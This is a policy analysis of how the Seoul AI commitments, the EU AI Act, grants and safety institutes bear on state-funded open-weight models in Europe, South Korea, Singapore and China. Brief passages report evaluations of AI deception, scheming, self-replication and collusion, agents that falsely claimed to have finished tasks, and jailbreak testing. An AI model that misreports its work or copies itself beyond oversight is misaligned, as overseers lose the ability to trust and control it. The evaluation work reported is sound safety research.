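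Some of these powers work differently on open-weight models. Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission adopted rules in July on how developers must give it access to their models. The Commission can evaluate an open model, however, by downloading it. Removal from the market is a much weaker remedy for open models because it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The AI Office would have to act before publication, but the Act gives it advance notice only of models with systemic risk.

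### OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA

The EU also funds open models itself, which gives it a contract with the developers in addition to the law. Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, the consortium of 20 European institutions that began work in February 2025. Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap* puts the budget for building the models at €37.4 million, of which about €20 million comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The budget doesn't include most of the computing. In December 2025, the project received 10 million GPU hours on European supercomputers, according to AI Sweden, one of the partners.

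The consortium spent its first year on data, training infrastructure, evaluation tools and early model development. In March 2026, its coordinator, Jan Hajič, said that it still had trouble "securing more compute for creating the final models" (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). It therefore had no final model yet to which a release condition could apply.

The EU's own description of the project, the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, lists compliance with the AI Act, transparency and use by European businesses as aims. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, compliance means having a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The publicly known terms of the grant include no safety test or capability threshold, and they don't mention the Seoul summit, although the EU endorsed both government texts there. The partners presumably expect to publish whatever they build,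 since the grant is meant to produce open models.

In February 2026, the European Commission invited proposals for a more ambitious project, an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June it selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. In its press release, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the Commission promises a model "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" that will be openly available in all 24 official EU languages. It states no condition that the model must meet before publication.

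EUROPA could be the first of these European projects to cross the systemic-risk threshold, depending on its design. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the team's own figure. A model trained on the same amount of text that used all of its 400 billion parameters for every token would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. If it used only about 6% of them at a time, as K2 Horizon does, it would need roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than Apertus. A consortium could therefore build a much more capable model than Apertus without being required to do safety testing for the Commission, unless the Commission designated the model as posing a systemic risk.

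### Spain's ALIA

Spain's government has closer control over its developer. ALIA is an initiative of the Ministry for Digital Transformation, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre, builds the models. Silicon's *This is ALIA, the AI promoted by the Spanish Government* reports an initial investment of €10.1 million from Spanish and European funds. The main model, ALIA-40B, has 40 billion parameters. The centre trained it on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5, and gave extra weight to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*. The prime minister announced the release.

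The first version was a base model, with little training in how to behave. In December 2025, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation released a version that can follow instructions and hold a conversation. The ministry's *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025) says that the developers aligned the model (trained it to behave as they intended) using data adapted to Spain's society and culture. In March 2026, the ministry publicised a challenge in which more than 1,000 people helped with the alignment.

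In a description reproduced by FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, the Barcelona centre warns that the version it released in 2026 has not gone through alignment, "unlike previous versions". The centre had trained it further to call other software, mostly in English, with some reasoning examples adapted from the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A model that can operate other software needs good judgement about harmful requests at least as much as one that only chats. The developers deserve credit for the warning, but the ministry must either have set no requirement to align models before publication or have allowed an exception.

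Spain joined the Seoul Declaration only through the EU, but its own government joined the Ministerial Statement. The ministry publicly describes ALIA as a project about language and technological independence, and no Seoul commitment is known to be part of ALIA's terms. AESIA, the agency that supervises AI in Spain, describes ALIA as transparent and in line with the AI Act. This is an odd role for a supervisor, and it fits Konisky and Teodoro's finding that governments are lenient with their own agencies. Fortunately, the AI Office, not AESIA, enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers.

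ALIA is also missing from both of AIAL's lists. The centre released the original model before August 2025, so it probably has until August 2027 to publish a data summary. The deadline for the later versions is less clear.

### Release conditions in grants

Grants are a convenient way to set conditions on a model's release, because the developer must accept the funder's terms and is usually still owed part of the money when the model is nearly ready. The EU's standard grant agreement already lets the Commission audit a project and reduce or end the grant if the partners break its terms. If the agreement also required an outside test before publication, no new institution would be needed to enforce that clause, although someone would still have to run the test.

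Conditions on computing time may work even better than conditions on money. OpenEuroLLM has staff and funding but not enough computing time for its final models, so it would have a strong reason to accept conditions from whoever supplied the rest. A supercomputer's operator can also see roughly how large a training run is and set terms before there are any weights to publish.

The Swiss case shows a weakness in this idea. CSCS granted the computing time for Apertus, but it also helped build the model and announced its release. A funder in that position shares the developer's interest in publishing on time, so it would be a poor judge of whether to delay a release. The Spanish ministry has a similar problem. The EU is less closely involved in OpenEuroLLM, but it pays only about half of the stated budget and has less influence over the partners once it has made the last payment.

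A grant condition can also conflict with the grant's other purposes. All of these funders are paying for openness, and a consortium that promised an open model could be in breach of contract if it kept the weights private. The contract would need to say in advance that the developer doesn't have to publish a model that proves dangerous. Without such a clause, funding contracts put more pressure on these developers to release their models than any diplomatic text puts on them to withhold them.

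### Whether diplomacy shaped the law

Domestic law and funding have influenced these developers more than diplomatic texts have. The Swiss team removed data and filled in a form because of the EU's AI Act, which Switzerland had no vote on, and both European projects cite the same law. The Seoul texts, which the Swiss and Spanish governments and the EU had all joined in some form, had no visible effect on the models. The law had more effect largely because it sets duties that a developer can carry out, while the Ministerial Statement was addressed to governments and set none.

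Nothing agreed at Seoul could have influenced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The EU's member states gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration, and negotiators had settled those rules months earlier. The Act therefore doesn't support the better reply, which is that diplomacy works through the law and developers should not be expected to cite it.

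The reply works better for the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance with the Act. The Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when such codes are drawn up. The Code's safety chapter closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Both call for a safety framework and for risk limits that the developer sets in advance. Under the Code, however, a regulator with the power to fine signatories can ask for the evidence.

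The developers' pledge at the Seoul summit probably influenced the Code, which would mean that the summit contributed a release condition to European regulation. The condition came from that pledge, not from either government text, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The Swiss project said in its summary that it had not signed the Code, and the safety chapter would not have applied to Apertus anyway.

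Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the American midterm elections have made agreement more likely. The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration six days after it selected EUROPA, but this did not add any such rules. The EU can also weaken its own law. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, though the duties for general-purpose models went ahead.

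EUROPA may show how firmly the Commission enforces those duties on a state-funded model. If the model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, the consortium will have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. The Commission would then be supervising a project that it chose and has publicly promised to make open. A delay on safety grounds would embarrass both the Commission and the consortium.

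## South Korea's and Singapore's national models

South Korea and Singapore are the fairest tests of whether the Seoul Declaration affects developers. Both governments endorsed it in their own names, and South Korea co-hosted the summit with the UK. Each has an AI safety institute and funds language models that anyone can download. If the Declaration had little effect on these models, a lack of endorsement can't be the reason, though it might be for the UAE or Switzerland.

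### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea picks its national models by competition. On 4 August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, for its Independent AI Foundation Model Project. According to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the state offered them AI chips, data and help with recruiting, and planned to drop one team every six months. The aim is a Korean model that can rival the leading American and Chinese ones.

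The chips are a large subsidy. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200s for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. An official quoted by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, put the cost of renting them for six months at about 40 billion won per team. The total for the three teams still in the contest is about 120 billion won, very roughly $80 million.

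The first round ended in January 2026 and eliminated two entrants, Naver Cloud and NC AI, instead of the expected one, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Naver, the country's largest internet company, did not meet the rules on originality. Its model used the vision encoder, the component that converts images into a form the model can process, from Alibaba's open model Qwen. The ministry then opened one more place, offering chips, data and the title "K-AI company", as Digital Today reported. A startup, Motif Technologies, won the place.

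Motif was out again when the ministry announced the second-round results on 18 August. The ministry at first withheld the teams' individual scores, then published them at Motif's request after the other teams agreed. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full list.

| Team and model | Parameters | Licence | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
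| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 billion | Apache 2.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 250 billion | Its own; commercial use allowed | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | Apache 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 314 billion | Commercial use only with written permission | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the strongest model on the benchmarks. The ministry said the model ranked tenth in the world on one widely used index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Motif lost because experts and users scored its model lower, and the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the model's weak points were usability and applicability.

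The ministry is expected to choose the last two teams in early 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, or by the end of 2026, according to Herald Economy's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

### Publishing first, judging afterwards

The ministry gave high marks for open-source policies when it selected the teams. All four second-round teams had put their weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 31 July 2026, according to 서 (2026), in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. In practice, a team that wants to compete publishes its model. The ministry evidently lets each team choose its licence, since Motif's was much more restrictive than the others. LG used its own licence in the first round and switched to Apache 2.0 for the second. The contest rewards wide use, which gives teams a reason to loosen their terms, though LG may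 have had other reasons.

Safety counts for little, if anything, in the scoring. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 come from an index run by the company Artificial Analysis and 15 from tests by a Korean government agency. According to another article by 서, the index combines nine tests, which cover professional tasks, the use of banking software, coding, scientific and general reasoning, factual accuracy and long documents. The accuracy test penalises a model for making things up, but none of the nine measures whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The experts may have considered such risks, since the ministry said that LG's model did well on reliability and risk management, but the published scores do not list risk separately.

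The order of events matters more than the weighting of the criteria. The teams released their weights by the end of July, a panel of ordinary users tried the models from 8 to 11 August, and the ministry announced the results a week later. If a judge had found a dangerous capability, the ministry could have marked the team down or taken away its chips, but thousands of people might already have had the model. A safety criterion in this contest would therefore give teams an incentive for the next round, but it would not be a condition of release.

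The ministry could reverse the order without new legislation by asking the teams to submit their models for testing a few weeks before publication, and making the next allocation of chips depend on their doing so. It worked out the second-round rules with the teams over several meetings, and in August it had not yet settled the rules for the third. Few governments in these cases can set terms this often, because most grants run for years, while these teams must earn their support again every six months.

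It is reasonable to argue that there was nothing to test for in the models of 2026. According to Money Today (2026), the ministry sees a significant gap between Korean models and the global frontier, and is considering a major restructuring of the project because of it. The argument will be weaker if the project succeeds, and the ministry is also reviewing plans to support the development of frontier-level models.

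### A safety institute that tests released models

South Korea opened the Korea AI Safety Institute in November 2024, six months after the country's leaders supported such institutes in the Seoul Declaration. The Seoul summit's influence also shows in the institute's choice of risks. Its page *AI Safety Assessment* refers to "global discussions" and gives as examples models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight. These are the two dangers in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which describes them in very similar words.

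By April 2026 the institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models. It tested none of them before release, the ministry told Money Today for *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for the institute to receive an unreleased model, and the ministry did not say whether it would create one.

The newspaper contrasts this with the United States, where five companies give the government early access to their models. The American scheme would suit South Korea poorly. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials and companies discussed exempting open-weight models, and a Korean version with that exemption would cover none of the models in the national competition.

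The institute has also said little about what it found. In May 2026 it published the list of 42 models and the kinds of test, but no results (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다*). The exception is the technology company Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which scored better on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 (MLex, 2025, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*). Kakao was not one of the ministry's chosen teams. People in the industry told 이 that the institute had been reluctant to expose the gap between foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the national project. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, now promises to publish as much as possible unless the developer refuses.

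The institute's position helps explain that reluctance. It belongs to ETRI, a large state research organisation under the science ministry, and ETRI was a member of NC AI's team until the team was eliminated in January. During the first round, the obvious outside tester was therefore part of an organisation on a competing team, and the ministry overseeing both was running the contest and announcing its successes. Konisky and Teodoro's finding that governments go easy on their own agencies largely applies here. There is no sign that the institute favoured anyone, but a body in this position would find it hard to tell the ministry to hold back a national model.

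The institute's technical work is nonetheless getting more serious. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes tests of cybersecurity, national security risks and the autonomous behaviour of agents. In 2026 the institute or its ministry also made agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These cover evaluation methods, Korean-language tests and, in Anthropic's case, attempts to make AI agents misbehave. The US technology deal with South Korea also gives the institute an American partner. The institute has the skills to check a national model before publication, but it has not been instructed to do so.

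### The AI Basic Act

South Korea also has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties resemble those the EU imposes on models with systemic risk. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for managing them and report to the ministry. These duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

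None of the national models is likely to be close to the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. K-EXAONE 2.0, the largest, uses about 37 billion of its 750 billion parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so LG would have needed some 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 30 times as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus. The ministry has also said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The law therefore adds no release condition for the models the state is paying for, though it could for a much larger successor.

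The Act has had some effect on how companies work. The telecoms company KT, which the ministry did not select in 2025, designed its system for assessing AI risks partly by analysing the Act, according to its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025). The Swiss team responded to the European law in much the same way.

### What each route asked of Naver

Naver went through both routes. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and in June, months before the deadline, published the safety framework they called for. The framework covers loss of control and misuse, and provides for an evaluation of Naver's most capable systems every three months.

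It is less certain how much the pledge changed. Naver had already been running a red team, a group that attacks its models to find their faults, since 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. The pledge probably led the company to write down and extend its existing practices. This is still useful to outsiders, who can now compare Naver's conduct with the pledge's text.

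The government asked Naver for originality, performance and a model that others could use, but not, at least publicly, for the thresholds Naver had promised at a summit the government had hosted. It enforced the requirements it did set. Naver lost its place, its chips and considerable prestige over a borrowed component, and The Asia Business Daily reports that the evaluators did not take Naver's explanation into account.

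The ministry checked where the parts of a model had come from, which requires expertise and access, and then acted against Naver, one of the country's most powerful companies. This is strong evidence that a government can impose a technical condition on a state-funded developer when it cares about the result. Checking for dangerous capabilities is harder, but the institutional steps would be the same. Naver was also the only team leader that had accepted a release condition, by signing the Seoul pledge. After it left, the competition did not set a release condition for the remaining teams.

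### SEA-LION

Singapore spends much less and has chosen a different strategy. In December 2023 it began a two-year National Multimodal LLM Programme worth S$70 million (about $51 million), funded by the state's National Research Foundation (IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*). The programme supports two families of models, including SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), which the public programme AI Singapore builds. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at the digital ministry, praised SEA-LION's achievements at a conference on the model (Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). His ministry signed the Pax Silica Declaration two weeks later, so the same ministry promotes the model and signs international agreements.

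AI Singapore now mostly takes other developers' open models and trains them further on regional text. The third version of its SEA-LION model, described in the technical paper *SEA-LION*, started from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and covered 11 languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Khmer and Lao. A 2025 version used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba trained that model on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluations. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus, so TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) overstates the shift by presenting it as a change of supplier.

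SEA-LION therefore depends on safety decisions that people elsewhere have already made. The variant built on Apertus inherits the Swiss team's filtering of its training data. Meta and Google signed the Seoul pledge, but Alibaba did not. Singapore's government has no say in any of these releases, so its Seoul commitments could matter only when AI Singapore has finished its additional training and decides whether to publish.

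AI Singapore warns that its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a 27-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.6, "has not been aligned for safety", and leaves safety training to developers and users. The early Falcon models and Spain's ALIA did the same. The model has a permissive MIT licence, and the National Research Foundation is listed as the funder. This version may already be out of date, since the *AI Singapore* page in the LLM Reference catalogue lists a fifth generation from November 2026 with a 397-billion-parameter model.

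AI Singapore has a reasonable defence for releasing SEA-LION openly. Anyone who wants a capable model for a bad purpose can already download Qwen, and improving its Burmese or Tamil seems unlikely to make it much more dangerous, so withholding SEA-LION would protect almost nobody. AI Singapore has also released separate guardrail models for the region, which check another model's inputs and outputs, but people who download SEA-LION do not have to use them.

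That defence doesn't address the risk that additional training can weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody intends it. The harm would fall on ordinary users in languages for which few other safety tests exist. A modest release condition would have developers compare how the adapted model and its base respond to harmful requests in each of the adapted model's languages, and publish the results. AI Singapore may do this internally, but no public rule requires it, and nothing suggests that Singapore's AI safety institute tests SEA-LION before release.

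### From the Statement of Intent to a network

The Seoul Declaration produced one mechanism that deals directly with testing. In its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders agreed to work towards compatible testing methods and listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together. They also stated an ambition to build an international network. The text does not oblige governments to test any models, including their own.

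The network followed in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In their mission statement, published by ISED Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they planned joint research, common testing practices and shared guidance. SEA-LION, the Korean models and the EU's projects come from members, but Falcon, K2 Horizon, Apertus and the Chinese models do not, because the UAE, Switzerland and China are not members.

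Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have since run several joint tests. The first was a pilot on the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had been public for months. Several institutes ran the same tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared their findings. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* focuses much more on lessons about testing methods, such as how differences in the testers' approaches affected the results, than on what the model could do.

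Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on how well models keep to safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Korean, Malay, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI judges that marked the answers. This is almost exactly the test that SEA-LION needs. After the exercise, Singapore's national programme published a model in seven Southeast Asian languages with no safety alignment.

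A later exercise covered AI agents, and in 2026 the Korean and Singaporean institutes ran another on their own. They examined whether agents leak sensitive data while following normal instructions. Agents that did their tasks well often still handled data badly, and some claimed to have finished tasks without using the necessary tools. The Korean institute published the report on 15 June, identifying the models only as A, B and C. It was the institute's first report with detailed figures, so cooperation with Singapore seems to have made the institute more open than it had been about its own tests.

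In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety". The new name fairly describes what the members had already been doing. They never had power over releases, so they lost none, but the new name makes them less likely to seek it.

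They met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice for outside organisations that evaluate models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. The last of these is particularly important for open weights, because anyone can retrain them. A Korean or Singaporean official writing a release condition could now refer to an agreed method, which did not exist in 2024.

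No state-funded model is known to have gone through any of these tests before its release. The ministry's answer to Money Today confirms this for South Korea up to August 2026. The tests the members have described used models already on the market or withheld the models' names. In a companion piece to the guidance, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. So far, the decisions to publish the Korean and Singaporean national models have not depended on an evaluator's findings.

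## China's state-backed laboratories

China's government joined neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. Yet in July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a safety framework with explicit risk thresholds, which no public institute in the UAE, Switzerland, Spain or Singapore is known to have done. This suggests that the two texts are not what makes state-funded developers careful.

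### Public laboratories and private companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with backing from the city government. It publishes the Intern family of open models, including Intern-S1, a 241-billion-parameter model for scientific work that builds on Alibaba's Qwen3. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government, and several universities and technology companies took part. Its open releases include the Aquila language models and BGE, a family of models for searching text.

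Both are non-profit research bodies that rely on public money, so they resemble the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi more than the companies behind China's best-known open models. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and has state funds among its investors, but it sells its models and has other shareholders to satisfy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are private companies too. A state fund's shareholding alone does not make a company a state-funded developer, because the fund may not have paid for the company's models.

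In China, the distinction between state-backed and private developers is a weaker guide to government control than it would be elsewhere, because the government can also summon private companies. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

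### The Shanghai framework

The laboratory wrote its framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it normally while monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. The developer chooses the zone by considering where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

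In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) applied these thresholds to 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers and found that none crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | New tests in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No |
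| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No |

Many of the tests set practical tasks, such as breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text or finding the mistakes in a biological laboratory protocol. The self-replication test examined whether an agent could copy its weights, code and software onto another machine without supervision. The result for biological and chemical weapons was the least reassuring, because the laboratory said it would need much more detailed work before drawing a firm conclusion. It also found that newer models were getting lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

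Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report with 13 newer models and harder tests. The models solved easy and moderate hacking tasks quickly but failed tasks that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own errors. In another experiment, training a model on data in which only 1–5% of the examples were flawed made it dishonest on unrelated subjects. AI Singapore and others who retrain open models run the same risk.

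Neither report tested any of the laboratory's own models. Intern-S1's omission from the first is understandable, because the evaluations ended on 10 July 2025 and the model came out later that month. The second covered models available up to the end of January 2026, including open models from Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but not Intern-S1. The laboratory may have tested Intern-S1 separately, but there is no public evidence that the framework has ever delayed or changed one of the laboratory's releases.

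This may be why METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* leaves the laboratory out of its list of twelve developers with such policies. The companies on that list described what they would do with their own models, while the Shanghai framework reads more like guidance for developers in general.

The laboratory and Concordia AI published a second version in July 2026, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. This version fits open models poorly. As Tse and colleagues explain, its yellow-zone measures include verifying users' identities, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. The laboratory could not apply these safeguards to its own models because it gives them away.

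### What prompted the framework

The Seoul summit could have influenced the laboratory indirectly, by making it normal for leading developers to have safety frameworks. But the laboratory's first test report suggests an earlier influence, tracing the discussion of frontier risks to work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, some of it from 2023, before the summit. The laboratory also ran some of its tests on Inspect, the British AI safety institute's free testing software.

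Personal contacts probably helped bring about the Shanghai laboratory's framework. In March 2024 BAAI co-hosted a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines on AI, including on self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. That July the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, took part in a safety forum with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI risks. Concordia AI organised the forum and co-wrote the laboratory's framework a year later. But BAAI had such contacts too and is not known to have published a comparable framework, so contacts can't be the whole explanation.

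The laboratory also had a domestic audience. It published its framework in the same month as the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, which Shanghai hosts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference that year. Shanghai wants to be a centre for AI governance, so a serious safety document was obviously useful to the city then. Officials may have encouraged the laboratory, but no public instruction is known.

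China's internet regulator guided the development of a national AI Safety Governance Framework, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading research labs contributed to the second version. The framework's requests on open models, which mostly concern what happens after release, are for developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

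The most likely explanation is therefore foreign companies' published policies, contact between scientists, and an official climate that rewarded attention to safety. Diplomacy may have contributed to that climate, but the laboratory had made no commitment and still produced more than the institute in Abu Dhabi, which had made one.

### Zhipu's late framework

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but the Chinese government did not join the Ministerial Statement that followed. The company missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework and continued to publish model weights in the meantime. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, explained in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that openness had made the company better known and that Americans would not accept a closed service from a Chinese company.

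The company became more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave access to vetted security partners, who evaluated the model in controlled settings. It then opened the model to more users over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. No state-funded developer in the other countries is known to have staged a release this way.

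In November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline, Zhipu and Concordia AI published their framework for open-weight models. It adapts the Shanghai laboratory's zones to open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. A developer can publish the weights of a green model but not those of a red one. For a yellow model, it should release the model in stages, restrict access to approved users, or keep the model on its own servers while it decides.

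A model's zone depends on what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, so the developer has to try retraining the model for harmful purposes before release. The Swiss team and MBZUAI did not report such a test. Models well behind the frontier need only simplified evaluations. Under the framework, developers should also consider how well society could cope with the harm, for example whether companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. This is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to verify, because two developers could judge the same model differently.

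Whether the document fulfils the Seoul pledge is debatable. It contains most of what the pledge required, including safeguards, thresholds and a procedure for models that exceed them. But it is advice to the whole industry, and Zhipu does not clearly commit itself to follow it. The document relies on the UN's scientific panel, the Chinese national framework and the EU's Code of Practice but does not mention the Seoul pledge, so Zhipu was probably not seeking credit for keeping it.

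Pressure from Beijing explains the new caution at least as well. Reports of the commerce ministry's meetings with Zhipu and its competitors appeared in early July, and the staged release followed in August. Commercial motives may also have contributed, since participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues attributed Chinese companies' move towards staged releases to commercial pressure. Views within Zhipu evidently differed. In July a senior engineer there told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of its largest models changed little, because few people had the computing power to threaten China with them.

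### Beijing's own release condition

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models. While it consulted on the final rules, it began requiring companies to register certain transfers abroad. Developers therefore had to complete a step with their government before certain releases, which Seoul had not required. Publishing a model's weights can count as an export, although AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that offering a model over the internet does not. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad.

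The ministry says it wants partly to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. It also wants to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals. It promises simplified licences for open-source exports and would exempt technology that is already public. Registration is not known to include a safety test, but it could give officials notice of a release while they can still stop it. It is unclear from published accounts whether the registration requirement also applies to Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI.

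Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed requiring a filing for ordinary open models and a security assessment for frontier models, with developers generally withholding models important to national security. Huang Li would ban publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang point out that no law yet contains these tiers.

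At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's support for open source but also warned specifically about losing control of AI, the first time he is known to have done so. Kendra Schaefer, one of the analysts in DigiChina's *Forum*, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

### Declarations and the UN

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the EU. The declaration assigns developers of the most powerful models a particular responsibility for safety, including testing, but doesn't mention open weights. China's absence from the Seoul texts six months later therefore did not mean that it rejected international agreement on AI safety altogether.

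It also endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that 86 countries had endorsed the declaration when it was released. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States, the UAE, Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore, so the home governments of nearly all the developers discussed so far have endorsed the declaration.

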